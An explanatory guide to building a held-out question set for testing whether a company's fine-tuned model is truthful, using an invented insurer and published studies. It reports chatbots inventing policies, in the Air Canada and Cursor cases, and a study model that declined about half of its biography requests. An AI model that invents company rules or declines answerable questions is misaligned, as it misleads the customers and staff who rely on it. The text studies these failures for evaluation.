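# Building a held-out question set from a company's own knowledge to test whether its fine-tuned model is truthful

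## What such a question set is and what it can show

A held-out question set is a collection of questions with verified answers that a company keeps out of a language model's training and uses to test the model afterwards. The questions cover the company's own rules, prices, procedures and past decisions. Each one comes with a reference answer and a record of the document that supports it. A person or a program judges the model's answer against the reference answer. A company needs such a set most when it has trained a model further on its own documents, because that training can add knowledge of the business but can also make the model give false answers to questions it used to answer correctly.

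A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it, which also enables it to answer questions. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. Usually, the company supplies questions with the answers it wants, and the training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the output resembles those answers. The fine-tuned model can then answer questions closed-book, using only what it learned in training. With retrieval, a search system finds relevant passages in the company's documents and gives them to the model along with each question. A question set can test either arrangement, but only the closed-book test isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because retrieved passages can also help or mislead the model.

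### Why public tests are of little use here

Public tests of factual knowledge need answers that anyone can check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,104 closed-book questions and includes only those whose answers Wikipedia supports, so that each fact was probably in every model's training data. This rule makes comparisons between general models fair, but it excludes everything that a company writes down only for its own staff.

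Company documents are private, and they also have features that public collections lack. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) lists internal codenames and acronyms, misfiled documents, near-duplicates, and versions that contradict each other or are out of date. The benchmark includes these features in about 500,000 documents from an imaginary software company. It helps people compare search systems, but it can't test whether a model describes a real insurer's tariff correctly.

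Without documents or fine-tuning, a model may know almost nothing about a company. For *Orbit AI* (2026), Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues invented a small workplace and wrote 32 questions that could each be answered from a single source. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored about 8% without documents (closed-book) and 59% with document retrieval. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) tested a model on 15 documents. Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 0% closed-book and 59% with retrieval; after fine-tuning, it scored 84% closed-book. According to the paper, the automatic scoring favoured the fine-tuned model because it had learned the expected style of answer, so its lead over retrieval may be smaller than it looks.

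The starting point is not always so low. In the closest published case to the one considered here, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Wnuan*, fine-tuned a model on a real company's internal documents and tested it closed-book on 707 questions. Before any fine-tuning, the model gave acceptable answers to 53% of them, partly because 160 of the questions concerned general knowledge and "acceptable" included partly correct answers. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs raised the figure to 80%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours the better ones, raised it to 92%. Over the same two stages, the model's average on three public tests fell from 88.6% to 83.4%, so someone looking only at those tests would have concluded that the training had made the model worse.

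### Accuracy, truthfulness and faithfulness

An answer is accurate if it is right, which in practice means that it agrees with the reference answer. Truthfulness is a weaker requirement. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) defined a truthful answer as one that avoids asserting anything false, so they counted "I don't know" as truthful. Such an answer, in which the model declines because it does not know or cannot tell, is an abstention. They pointed out that a model that replied "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful, so they scored informativeness separately. Their best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully but only 21% both truthfully and informatively.

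Faithfulness concerns a document that somebody has supplied to the model: the answer is faithful if the document supports what it asserts. The document itself may be wrong. (Honesty is a neighbouring term with a different meaning. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's statements with its apparent beliefs, so a model can be honest and mistaken.)

An invented insurer gives an example. Its claims manual allows a claims handler to settle household water damage up to 5,000 euros without a team leader's approval. Until the end of February 2026 the limit was 3,000 euros. An employee asks for the current limit, and the retrieval system fetches the old version of the manual by mistake. The model might answer in any of these ways:

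| Answer | Accurate | Truthful | Faithful to the supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5,000 euros" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "3,000 euros" | No | No | Yes |
| "I cannot tell what the current limit is" | No | Yes | No claim to check |

The answer "3,000 euros" is the troublesome one because it would pass a check against the supplied document. Gupta and colleagues also note that a response can be faithful and still incorrect.

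Test results also show that a model can score well on one of these properties and poorly on another. Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on closed-book questions and 36% on questions whose answers had to be based on a supplied document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% and 62%. A faithfulness score would therefore have been a poor guide to what either model knew.

Models with similar accuracy can still differ in truthfulness. On the same closed-book questions, o3 was right 57.0% of the time and GPT-5 55.7%, but o3 abstained on 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.3%. If the remaining answers are counted as wrong, o3 was wrong about 41% of the time and GPT-5 about 31%. For an employee who acts on the answers, that ten-point difference in wrong answers matters much more than the one-point difference in accuracy.

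Something similar seems to hold for company knowledge. Shi and colleagues put 707 enterprise questions to the model they later fine-tuned and to a commercial model, MiniMax-M3. The two gave acceptable answers almost equally often (53% and 52%), but automatic judges found unsupported facts in 66% of the first model's answers and 36% of MiniMax-M3's. The exact figures should be read with some caution because the two models did not run under matched conditions and, in a sample that a company expert also marked, the judges missed about a third of the answers in which the expert found unsupported facts.

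A company that cares about truthfulness therefore has to count right answers, false answers and abstentions separately, because a single score can mislead in either direction. In a closed-book test on Gupta and colleagues' invented workplace, Gemini scored 23% overall on 80 questions. That score overstates how much the model knew about the workplace, since 20 of the 23 percentage points came from 16 questions that had no answer in the workplace's records, where it earned full marks for declining.

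### Why the same questions go to the model twice

The company asks the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, with the same wording and settings, and compares the scores. If the fine-tuned model answers 70% correctly, the company cannot tell whether fine-tuning produced that result without knowing how the original model scored.

Another reason to compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning is that fine-tuning can destroy knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) identified encyclopedic facts that a model reliably knew and facts that it did not. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 of each and kept a separate group of known facts out of training. Accuracy on that separate group reached 93% early on, while the model was still learning the format of the task, then fell by about 15 points as the model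 absorbed the unknown facts. When they repeated the training with known facts only, accuracy did not fall. They call a wrong answer a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, so applying their definition requires the earlier answers.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) identified the same cause by a different method in *Stick to What You Know*. When they limited the training answers to what the original model already knew, the fine-tuned model made fewer false statements. Both groups used small models, of eight billion parameters or fewer, and it is uncertain how large the damage would be in other models. Still, the damage appeared when models were taught facts they did not know, and a company that fine-tunes a model on internal documents is mostly teaching it such facts. The company can't simply leave them out, since teaching them is the purpose.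 Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points, while the model still learned the new facts, by penalising it during training for drifting from its earlier outputs. A company would again need to test its own model before and after fine-tuning to learn whether such a remedy had worked.

Repeating the same questions also shows which answers changed. In Shi and colleagues' last training stage, 101 unacceptable answers became acceptable and 20 acceptable ones became unacceptable. The overall score shows only the net gain of 81, so a company would want to read the 20 answers that got worse.

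### Fine-tuning data, development set and sealed final set

The company needs to keep three sets of material separate. The fine-tuning data are the examples or texts it trains the model on. The development set contains questions it leaves out of training but uses to make decisions about training, such as how long to train, what other material to mix in, or which of several versions to keep. The company keeps the final set sealed until it has made all those decisions.

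The development set cannot replace the final set because the team has already used it to choose a version of the model. If a team tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best score, that version probably owes part of its lead to luck on those questions. Testing it on new questions removes that advantage. Shi and colleagues kept 900 questions for development and opened their 707 final questions only after they had settled on the training recipe. They did not train on either set.

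A held-out set can lose its independence even if no one trains on its questions. Gupta and colleagues wrote their 80 held-out questions separately from the first version of their scoring rules. They later corrected a rule and rescored two of Gemini's answers to those questions, and they acknowledge that the set is no longer fully independent of the scoring. Rescoring two answers in 80 hardly changes the result, but a company that adjusts its rules each time an answer looks unfairly marked will gradually turn its final set into a second development set.

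### The invented insurer and its 600 questions

The invented insurer holds 4,000 internal documents, among them underwriting rules, tariffs, claims manuals and descriptions of procedures. It has made 40,000 question-answer pairs from them, ten per document on average, and these are its fine-tuning data. The snapshot date, up to which company documents entered the fine-tuning data, is 30 June 2026. Its final set is to have 600 questions, with the development questions kept separately. The 600 fall into groups, so that learning, generalisation and outdated knowledge do not blur into one score:

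| Number of questions | What they ask about | What is held out |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Facts in the fine-tuning data, with newly written questions | The question |
| 120 | Facts that the insurer kept out of the fine-tuning data | The question and the fact |
| 80 | Facts that arose or changed after 30 June 2026 | The question and the period |

If the fine-tuned model answers 420 of the 600 questions correctly, the insurer knows that the model's accuracy on those questions is 70%, but not how often employees would get a correct answer in their daily work. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction between accuracy on a test's questions and a broader measure of performance. How well the 70% predicts accuracy in daily work depends on how closely the questions resemble what employees ask. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated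 Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice on draft guidance for companies that develop or deploy models, also says that automated tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

Real companies have built comparable sets, though outsiders cannot borrow them. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a closed-book test on a company's internal safety and compliance documents, for which people wrote the questions by hand and reviewed them against the sources. Its authors release no examples because the documents are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues withhold their documents and full question set as well. The insurer has to write its own. One complete record, invented like the insurer, looks like this:

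| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and group | No. 217; new question on a fact in the fine-tuning data |
| Question | Up to what amount may a claims handler settle a household water-damage claim without a team leader's approval? |
| Reference answer | Up to and including 5,000 euros per claim |
| Source passage | "Claims handlers may settle water damage under household policies up to and including EUR 5,000 per claim. Higher amounts require a team leader's approval." |
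| Document version | Household Claims Manual, section 4.2, version 7 |
| Validity dates | From 1 March 2026; no end date |
| Owner | Head of household claims |
| Reviewer | Senior claims handler; checked on 14 September 2026 |

Each of Shi and colleagues' records contains a question, a reference answer, a source and a label for the business area. The insurer's record adds the version and the validity dates because its facts change. Cheng and colleagues could restrict their closed-book test to facts that never change or questions that include a date. An insurer that did the same would have to leave out much of what its staff need to know. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) describe how a workplace decision may first appear in an email, change in a later discussion and end up in a ticket or a launch note. An answer copied from any one of these may have been correct for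 only a few weeks.

The owner is responsible for the rule and can settle what it is when documents conflict. The reviewer checks that the reference answer follows from the passage and that the question has only one reading. In record 217, for example, the reviewer might ask the owner whether "per claim" still holds when one burst pipe damages two flats. When version 8 of the manual appears, the insurer can search for every record that cites version 7 and have each record's owner confirm or correct the answer before the next test.

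## Deciding what counts as true when the company is the source

The 5,000-euro limit in record 217 is correct because the invented insurer chose it. But if the insurer states in its brochure that no competitor pays claims faster, approving the brochure doesn't make that true. Whoever writes a reference answer therefore first has to know what kind of statement it contains, because that determines where to look for proof.

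### Three kinds of company statement

Company rules, such as holiday entitlement, refund terms and approval limits, are true because the company decided them. The reviewer checks an answer about a rule against the source of record, the document or system the company treats as authoritative.

A claim about the world, such as one about a product's failure rate or a legal duty, is true or false whatever the company thinks. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the company, such as an independent test, a regulator's statistics or the text of a law. If the company's own measurements are the only figures available, an auditor or another outsider should have checked them, and the reference answer should name the measurement and the period it covers.

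A company position is a view or a value, for instance that software should never reject a claim without a person's involvement. A question can test whether the model reports the position correctly. It can't test whether the position is right, because the company's records only prove that the company holds it. (Professional matters on which experts defensibly differ need separate treatment.)

One subject can produce questions of every kind, as these examples from the insurer show:

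| Kind | Question | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company rule | Who must approve the rejection of a household claim? | The current claims manual |
| Claim about the world | Must an insurer give its reasons when it rejects a claim? | The text of the law, with a lawyer's reading |
| Claim about the world | How many of the insurer's rejections did the ombudsman overturn in 2025? | The ombudsman's published figures |
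| Company position | What is the insurer's view on letting software reject claims? | A statement that the board has approved |

Some sentences mix these kinds of claim. "Customers must report damage within 30 days" is a company rule if it describes the insurer's contract terms, but the law may give customers longer. The insurer then needs one question about its terms and another about the customer's legal position.

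A question that puts "according to the brochure" in front of a doubtful claim can be graded without outside checks, but it only tests whether the model remembers the brochure. It doesn't test whether the model would answer truthfully when an employee asks if the insurer really pays faster than its competitors.

A company cannot decide every fact about itself, as a recent German case shows. The law firm MME (2026) reports that a chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and in aesthetic medicine, but they held neither title. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the replies as the company's own misleading commercial acts and ordered the company to stop, though the judgment was not yet final in June. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that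 sued, the clinic's website had advertised specialist titles for some employed doctors but never for the directors. Checking the chatbot's reply against the website would have shown that the claim was unsupported, but a reviewer would have had to ask the responsible medical chamber which titles the directors actually held.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can publish two conflicting versions of the same rule, so its rules can be harder to check than they look. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Canada, involved such a conflict. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket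 was issued". The reply also linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after the journey. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although its representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against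 another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the reply. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada also based an argument on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but the tribunal dismissed it as unproven because the airline never supplied the relevant part. The insurer's reference answers are similarly unproven if nobody can produce the passage that decides the matter, because they then rest only on someone's memory of it.

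A model's output can cost a company money without becoming a source for its rules. The award against Air Canada did not make the chatbot's reply the airline's policy. On the evidence in the decision, the truthful answer to whether the airline accepted applications after travel was still no. Sixth Tone reported a similar ruling in China, where the Hangzhou Internet Court found that an AI assistant's promise of compensation did not bind its developer, because the developer had not authorised it to make commitments on the company's behalf.

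It is less clear what went wrong inside Air Canada's chatbot, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a trade press article, describes the 90-day rule as fabricated, but the chatbot may equally have repeated text that an employee had written.

A case from April 2025 leaves no such doubt. Customers of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, were being logged out when they switched devices. Fortune reported that a support bot told them by email that a new login policy was the reason. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell publicly confirmed that there was no such policy. A search of Cursor's documents would presumably not have found one either, but companies don't write everything down, so the search alone would not have proved that the policy didn't exist. Truell could settle the question because he could speak for the company.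 The insurer should likewise ask the owner of a subject to confirm any reference answer of the form "there is no such rule".

When an internal assistant makes the same kind of mistake, it is less likely to reach a newspaper. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, gives examples such as an assistant telling an employee that leave is unavailable or that a contract needs no legal review. An employee who believes such an answer may never complain, so the company can't rely on complaints to find the error.

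### Ranking sources and settling conflicts

The insurer should agree on how to rank its sources before it drafts any questions, so that nobody chooses a source because it supports a convenient answer. For each subject, such as household claims, premiums or staff leave, it names one owner and one source of record, which outranks all other documents. A signed policy in force outranks the intranet page that summarises it, and the premium system outranks a slide deck with a table of premiums. Emails and chat messages rank last.

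When two company documents conflict, the one with more authority should count as true, even if it is older. Date should decide only between versions of the same document. In a real company, a manager's chat message from June doesn't repeal a policy that the board signed in January. EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the test built on an imaginary software company, includes 20 questions on contradictory documents, typically with a newer document that invalidates facts in an older one. Relying on the newer document works there because Sun and colleagues built the pairs that way.

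Counting how many documents agree would be worse. Of the roughly 512,000 documents in Sun and colleagues' collection, about 286,000 are chat threads and only about 5,000 are wiki pages. If real companies have similar proportions, chat threads, the least reliable material, would make up most of the count.

When two documents disagree, the insurer takes these steps:

1. The reviewer checks whether the documents really concern the same product, customers and period.
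2. If they do, the higher-ranked document prevails. Between two versions of one document, the version in force prevails.
3. If rank does not settle the matter, the owner decides in writing and gives a reason.
4. If the owner can't decide, the question stays out of the final set.
5. The reviewer logs the conflict, however easy it was to settle.

The last step is useful even when the answer is obvious. The insurer made its fine-tuning data from all 4,000 documents, including the ones rejected in these comparisons, so the model may have learned the wrong version along with the right one. If the model later gives a wrong answer, the log helps the team explain it.

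Some company facts follow from several records although no single record contains them. *ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) has 907 questions built from a company's documents, organisational tables and operational records, and 234 of them depend on such unstated facts. For example, one record might list an engineer as working on a software module, and another might place the module within a project. Concluding that the engineer contributed to the project requires a rule that work on a part counts as work on the whole. Zheng and colleagues had people approve such rules, and recorded the rule and the records behind each conclusion. Weaker associations could suggest a question but could not establish its answer alone. The researchers also removed questions with more than one reasonable interpretation.

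The insurer needs the same care when it combines documents. The limit in record 217 applies to claims handlers. Suppose the staff directory lists a trainee in the claims department. Whether the trainee may settle a claim depends on whether trainees count as handlers, and the head of household claims has to decide that before anyone can write a reference answer.

### Three deadlines for the same claim

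Suppose that a draft question asks how long a customer has to report water damage, and a search of the invented insurer's documents finds three deadlines:

| Document | Date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Household policy conditions, 2026 edition, section 9.1 | In force for contracts that began on or after 1 January 2026 | 30 days after the customer discovers the damage |
| Intranet page, "Household claims at a glance" | Last edited on 12 May 2026 | 14 days |
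| Training slides for sales staff | October 2024 | 90 days |

The 14-day deadline on the intranet page is wrong, even though the page is the newest document. The policy conditions outrank the page, and the head of household claims, who is responsible for the subject, finds that the page's editor copied the deadline for theft by mistake.

The 90-day deadline in the slides is correct for customers with older contracts, who keep the deadline from the previous edition of the policy conditions. The draft question therefore has two correct answers, depending on the contract. The reviewer rewrites it as "How long does a customer whose household contract began on or after 1 January 2026 have to report water damage?" The reference answer is 30 days after the customer discovers the damage.

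The log entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conflict | No. 31; deadline for reporting household water damage |
| Versions found | 30 days (policy conditions); 14 days (intranet); 90 days (slides) |
| Decision | 30 days for contracts from 1 January 2026; 90 days for older contracts; 14 days for theft only |
| Reason | Policy conditions outrank the intranet page; the slides describe the previous edition |
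| Decided by | Head of household claims, 16 September 2026 |
| Follow-up | Correct the intranet page; date the slides; find the fine-tuning pairs that teach 14 days for water damage |

For their questions on contradictory documents, Sun and colleagues also wrote statements that an answer must not contain, to catch a model that gives only the outdated fact. The insurer can add that an answer must not give 14 days as the deadline for water damage. If the model gives that deadline anyway, the insurer can see from the log that it probably came from the intranet page.

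The owner's decision may still be wrong. Sun and colleagues observe that it is easier to check whether a newly found document is better than the current source than to prove that no better one exists. They therefore keep their reference answers open to revision, but hold corrections until the next release so that scores within a release remain comparable. If a claims handler later finds a signed amendment with a fourth deadline, the insurer should reopen the entry.

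### Errors in the company's own documents

Ranking and logging make the reference answers agree with the company's best records. This is enough for questions about company rules, but the company's best record of a claim about the world may be false. A critic could object that a set built only from company documents rewards a model for repeating the company's errors and flattering claims. Careful internal checking does not answer this objection. Even Zheng and colleagues, whose checks are unusually thorough, claim correctness only "relative to the audited enterprise world", meaning the world as the company's checked records describe it.

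To illustrate the damage with invented numbers, suppose the insurer's documents are wrong on 12 of the 600 questions. One version of the fine-tuned model repeats all 12 errors, while another answers those questions correctly. Each version gets 420 of the other 588 questions right.

| Where the 12 reference answers come from | Version that repeats the errors | Version that gives the true answers |
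|---|---|---|
| Company documents | 432 of 600 (72%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| Outside sources | 420 of 600 (70%) | 432 of 600 (72%) |

If the insurer took its reference answers from its own documents, it would keep the less truthful version. The objection is correct about 12 of the 600 questions, but it does not discredit the whole set. Those 12 are likely to include the questions on which the company would most like a flattering answer.

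Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning makes the problem worse. The original model may have learned from public texts what the law requires of an insurer. If an internal manual misstates the law and fine-tuning teaches the model that error, the model will score higher on questions built from the manual even though it now gets the law wrong.

The remedy is a separate group of questions whose reference answers come from outside sources and contradict known errors in the company's material. TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues, does something similar for the general public, with questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The insurer can find its own misconceptions in complaints, audit findings, letters from the regulator and corrections by its lawyers. In one invented example, a sales leaflet gives the share of household claims settled within ten days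 as 95%, but the regulator's figure for the same year is 81%. The question asks for this share, specifying the year and the type of claim, and its reference answer is 81%. The record also includes the leaflet's figure so that the marker can recognise the company's error if the model repeats it.

The insurer writes 40 such questions, keeps them out of the fine-tuning data and reports their score separately from the 600, because a few errors would be hard to notice in a combined score. It asks the model the 40 questions before and after fine-tuning. If the original model repeats the company's error on 5 of them and the fine-tuned model on 22, fine-tuning has probably taught the model many of the company's false claims. The insurer should then correct the documents and the training pairs made from them.

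If a company leaflet gives a false figure, the company can't use that figure as the correct answer in a test of truthfulness, even if the figure is approved and the sales department wants the assistant to give it. The company can still decide what its assistant should tell people. To test whether the model remembers the leaflet, the company can ask it what the leaflet claims.

These questions take longer to check than questions about company rules. Someone has to find outside evidence, confirm that it covers the same product and period, and make sure that "settled" means the same thing in the evidence as in the company's claim. If that takes two hours per question, and checking a rule against the source of record takes 20 minutes (both figures are invented for planning), forty questions take 80 hours instead of about 13. The insurer may also have to buy market data.

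Another drawback of the group is that it is a written list of errors the company knows about, so managers may resist it and the legal department will want to see it. They would do better to correct the documents promptly. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem with its chatbot, but by then Moffatt had already paid for the flights.

A group of questions built from known errors leaves out the errors nobody has noticed. To look for those, the insurer can draw 50 claims about the world at random from its documents and check each against outside evidence, which takes about 100 hours. If 5 of the 50 are false, the best estimate is that 10% of such claims in its documents are false, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The insurer can then add questions about these 5 errors to the group.

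## Keeping the questions apart from the fine-tuning data

Even a question with a correct, well-documented reference answer can be useless as a test if it also appears in the fine-tuning data, because a right answer may only show that the model can repeat a sentence. The company therefore has to decide, for each question, what to keep out of the training data: the wording of the question, the fact that answers it, the whole document, or everything after a certain date.

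### Four levels of separation

| Level | What stays out of the fine-tuning data | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question | This question and close copies of it; the fact stays in | Whether the model learned the fact well enough to answer a new question about it |
| Fact | Every training pair that gives away the answer | Closed-book: whether the model abstains or invents an answer |
| Document | The whole document and everything made from it | With the document supplied: whether the model can use unfamiliar evidence |
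| Period | Everything that arose or changed after the snapshot date | How the model copes with change, which needs a method of its own |

The invented insurer's record 217, on the 5,000-euro limit for water damage, is held out only at the question level. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the pair "What is the settlement limit for household water damage? 5,000 euros." The test question asks for the same figure in other words. To hold out the fact as well, the insurer would have to remove that pair and every other pair that reveals the limit, including any from training slides or from a table that lists all the approval limits.

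Facts from a held-out document can still appear in the training data. If the insurer withholds the household claims manual but trains on an intranet page that summarises it, the model may learn the limit from the page. A company that wants to claim that its test facts are separate from the training data has to search that data for the facts themselves.

### A closed-book model cannot know a fact it never saw

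Testing a model on examples it has never seen is right for much of machine learning, but mostly not for company facts. A spam filter trained on some emails should recognise spam in others because they share patterns. But nothing in the insurer's other documents implies that the excess on a stolen bicycle is 75 euros and not 100. If the insurer leaves that fact out of the training data, a model without access to the documents can answer correctly only by guessing, and a wrong answer doesn't show how well the training worked.

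In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) identified encyclopedic facts that a model never got right, fine-tuned it on other facts, and tested it on the unknown ones. Across ten fine-tuned versions, accuracy on the unknown facts never exceeded 3.2%.

The insurer needs to ask about both facts in the fine-tuning data and facts outside it, and to expect different things of the model on each. If it tests only facts from the data, a critic can say that the model had already seen the answers, but the model is bound to fail if it is tested only on unseen facts.

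The 400 new questions on trained facts test whether the model learned those facts, and a good model should answer them correctly. The other 120 questions cover unseen facts and test whether the model abstains or makes up an answer, so the best closed-book answer is usually "I don't know". Employees will certainly ask about things the training data don't cover, and they need the model to abstain on those questions.

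Using evidence is a separate ability, and testing it requires documents the model hasn't seen. The insurer made its training pairs from all 4,000 of its documents, so its only unseen documents are those issued after 30 June 2026. It can ask the model the 80 questions about that period twice, once closed-book and once with the source passage attached. A correct answer with the passage attached shows that the model can read and use an unfamiliar document.

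The insurer should be suspicious of a right answer to any of the 120 questions. The model may have guessed, for instance because many of the insurer's deadlines are 30 days. It may also have worked the answer out from related facts, or a copy of the fact may have slipped into the training data. The original model's answers show how many of the 120 a model can guess without any company training. If the original model gets 6 right, a score of 8 from the fine-tuned model needs little explanation, but with a score of 40 the insurer should look for a leak before it reports anything.

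### How fine-tuning can make a model invent answers

Invention is worth measuring because training a model on unfamiliar facts may teach it to make things up. Researchers had long suspected this, and Gekhman and colleagues tested it in 2024 on Google's PaLM 2-S model.

They prompted the model with ten sets of example questions and sampled its answers repeatedly. If it never gave the right answer to a question, they classed the fact as unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each fine-tuned model on questions not in the training data.

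The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As long as it had learned only a few of them, they did little harm. When training continued until the model had learned everything, accuracy on the test questions fell. With a training set that was half unknown, it dropped from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8%. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

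accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown facts and the model learns them all, U is 0.5 and the formula predicts a loss of about 4 points, close to the measured drop. The model also did worse on questions about types of fact that the training set didn't contain.

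Stopping the training early avoids most of this loss, but it doesn't suit the insurer, because the model would not yet have learned the facts the insurer wants to teach it. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered only 59% of the test questions but got 62% of those right, and further training no longer reduced that accuracy. The insurer can't do this with facts it wants to teach, but it could add some training questions on matters its documents don't cover, with "I don't know" as the answer, provided none of them resembles the 120.

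In the later paper *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes each (birth year, death year, university and subject studied). They taught a model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs. When every training example for one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Even a small amount of new material severely reduced accuracy if the model knew none of the examples of that type. Mixing in known examples of the same type reduced the effect, as did adding a little known material late in training.

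A company's internal approval limits or form numbers look much like the bad case, because a general model probably knows none of them. Dang and colleagues also found that the tendency to invent answers spreads mainly between questions with similar wording. If that holds for company data, the insurer should expect the model to invent answers most often when questions about unseen facts are worded like the training questions. The 120 should therefore include plenty of these, or the test will make the model look safer than it is.

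The loss of accuracy on known facts also depends on what the new facts are about. Kaplan and colleagues, whose experiments showed a loss of about 15 points, then taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the codes. After a million, it had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the codes.

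Their explanation is that the model stores new facts in the same place as old ones, so each new fact slightly disturbs stored facts about similar-looking things. In their mathematical account, the total disturbance to an old fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. It predicts which old facts will be disturbed more, but not by how much. For an insurer, this suggests that training on internal codes is fairly harmless, but that training on product names resembling those of other insurers could damage the model's stored facts about those insurers.

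Remedies have side effects that testing with a single group of questions would miss. Becker and colleagues removed from the training answers whatever the original model could not recall consistently. When asked for 500 short biographies, a small model trained in the ordinary way declined 4 times, and the evidence supported 36% of its claims. The model trained on the reduced answers declined 252 times, and the evidence supported 56% of its claims, but it made only about half as many supported claims in total. A model like this would score very well on the insurer's 120 unseen facts but might still disappoint employees by declining many of the 400 questions it should answer, so the insurer needs to consider both scores together.

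### Setting the reserve aside before training

The insurer has to choose the unseen facts before it fine-tunes the model. Once the model has trained on a fact, nobody can reliably remove it, and deleting the training pair doesn't change the model. The insurer could choose later from facts that happen to be missing from the training data, but those won't be typical. The pipeline that wrote the pairs may have skipped tables or dropped confusing passages, in which case the test would cover only that material.

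The invented insurer started with 170 candidate facts, each of which seemed to appear in only one document. A search found 50 of them elsewhere in the 4,000 documents, so the model would have learned them anyway from training pairs based on those other documents. The insurer dropped those 50 facts and removed the pairs that would have taught the remaining 120, which left 40,000 pairs in its fine-tuning data.

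Dropping the 50 is safer than trying to keep all 170 by finding and removing every repetition. A fact that turns up in a manual, a slide deck and two sets of meeting notes probably also turns up somewhere the search missed, and one remaining pair is enough to spoil the question. The 50 can stay in the training data, and some can move to the group of 400.

Dropping them leaves only facts that appear once, which are not a fair sample of company knowledge. Important rules tend to be repeated, so the 120 will lean towards obscure details. The model may invent answers about those details at a different rate than about everything else it doesn't know, so the insurer should report the result as applying only to facts that appear once.

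Managers may also object that the insurer is paying for a model and deliberately withholding facts from it. They have a point if the reserve contains facts that employees need every day, so those should stay in the training data. Withholding 120 other facts is a small loss, and retrieval can supply them in daily use. After the test, the insurer could also train a new version on all the facts, but that would be a different model, and the test scores would be only an estimate for it.

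### A heating company's 707 questions

The enterprise study by Shi and colleagues, published in August 2026, is an example of separation at the question level. The company appears to be Beijing District Heating Group, where one author works. Language models turned its documents into 221,294 question-answer pairs. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on these pairs and about 107,000 general examples to help it keep its other abilities. Company staff compiled the 707 test questions separately from this pipeline, using 217 source documents.

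The reinforcement learning that followed used 56,147 questions that the fine-tuned model still got wrong. Over the two stages, the share of acceptable answers rose from 52.76% to 80.06% and then to 91.51%. By the automatic judges' count, the share of answers with unsupported facts fell from 66% to 34% and then to 16%. The remaining mistakes often involved exact numbers, dates, responsible departments, document names and omitted conditions.

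The training pipeline evened out differences in format, then removed any row that exactly matched a test question. In a snapshot of the candidate pool from before this step, the filter removes 1,479 rows, which match 698 of the 707 test questions. Almost every test question was therefore in the pool word for word, about twice on average. People who write questions independently rarely choose identical wording, so the pool probably included material copied from the test questions or from a source they shared. Without the filter, the test would have mostly measured memory.

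The researchers then used embeddings to check what remained. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The median test question had a similarity of 0.93 to its nearest remaining training question, and 458 of the 707 test questions had a similarity of 0.90 or higher.

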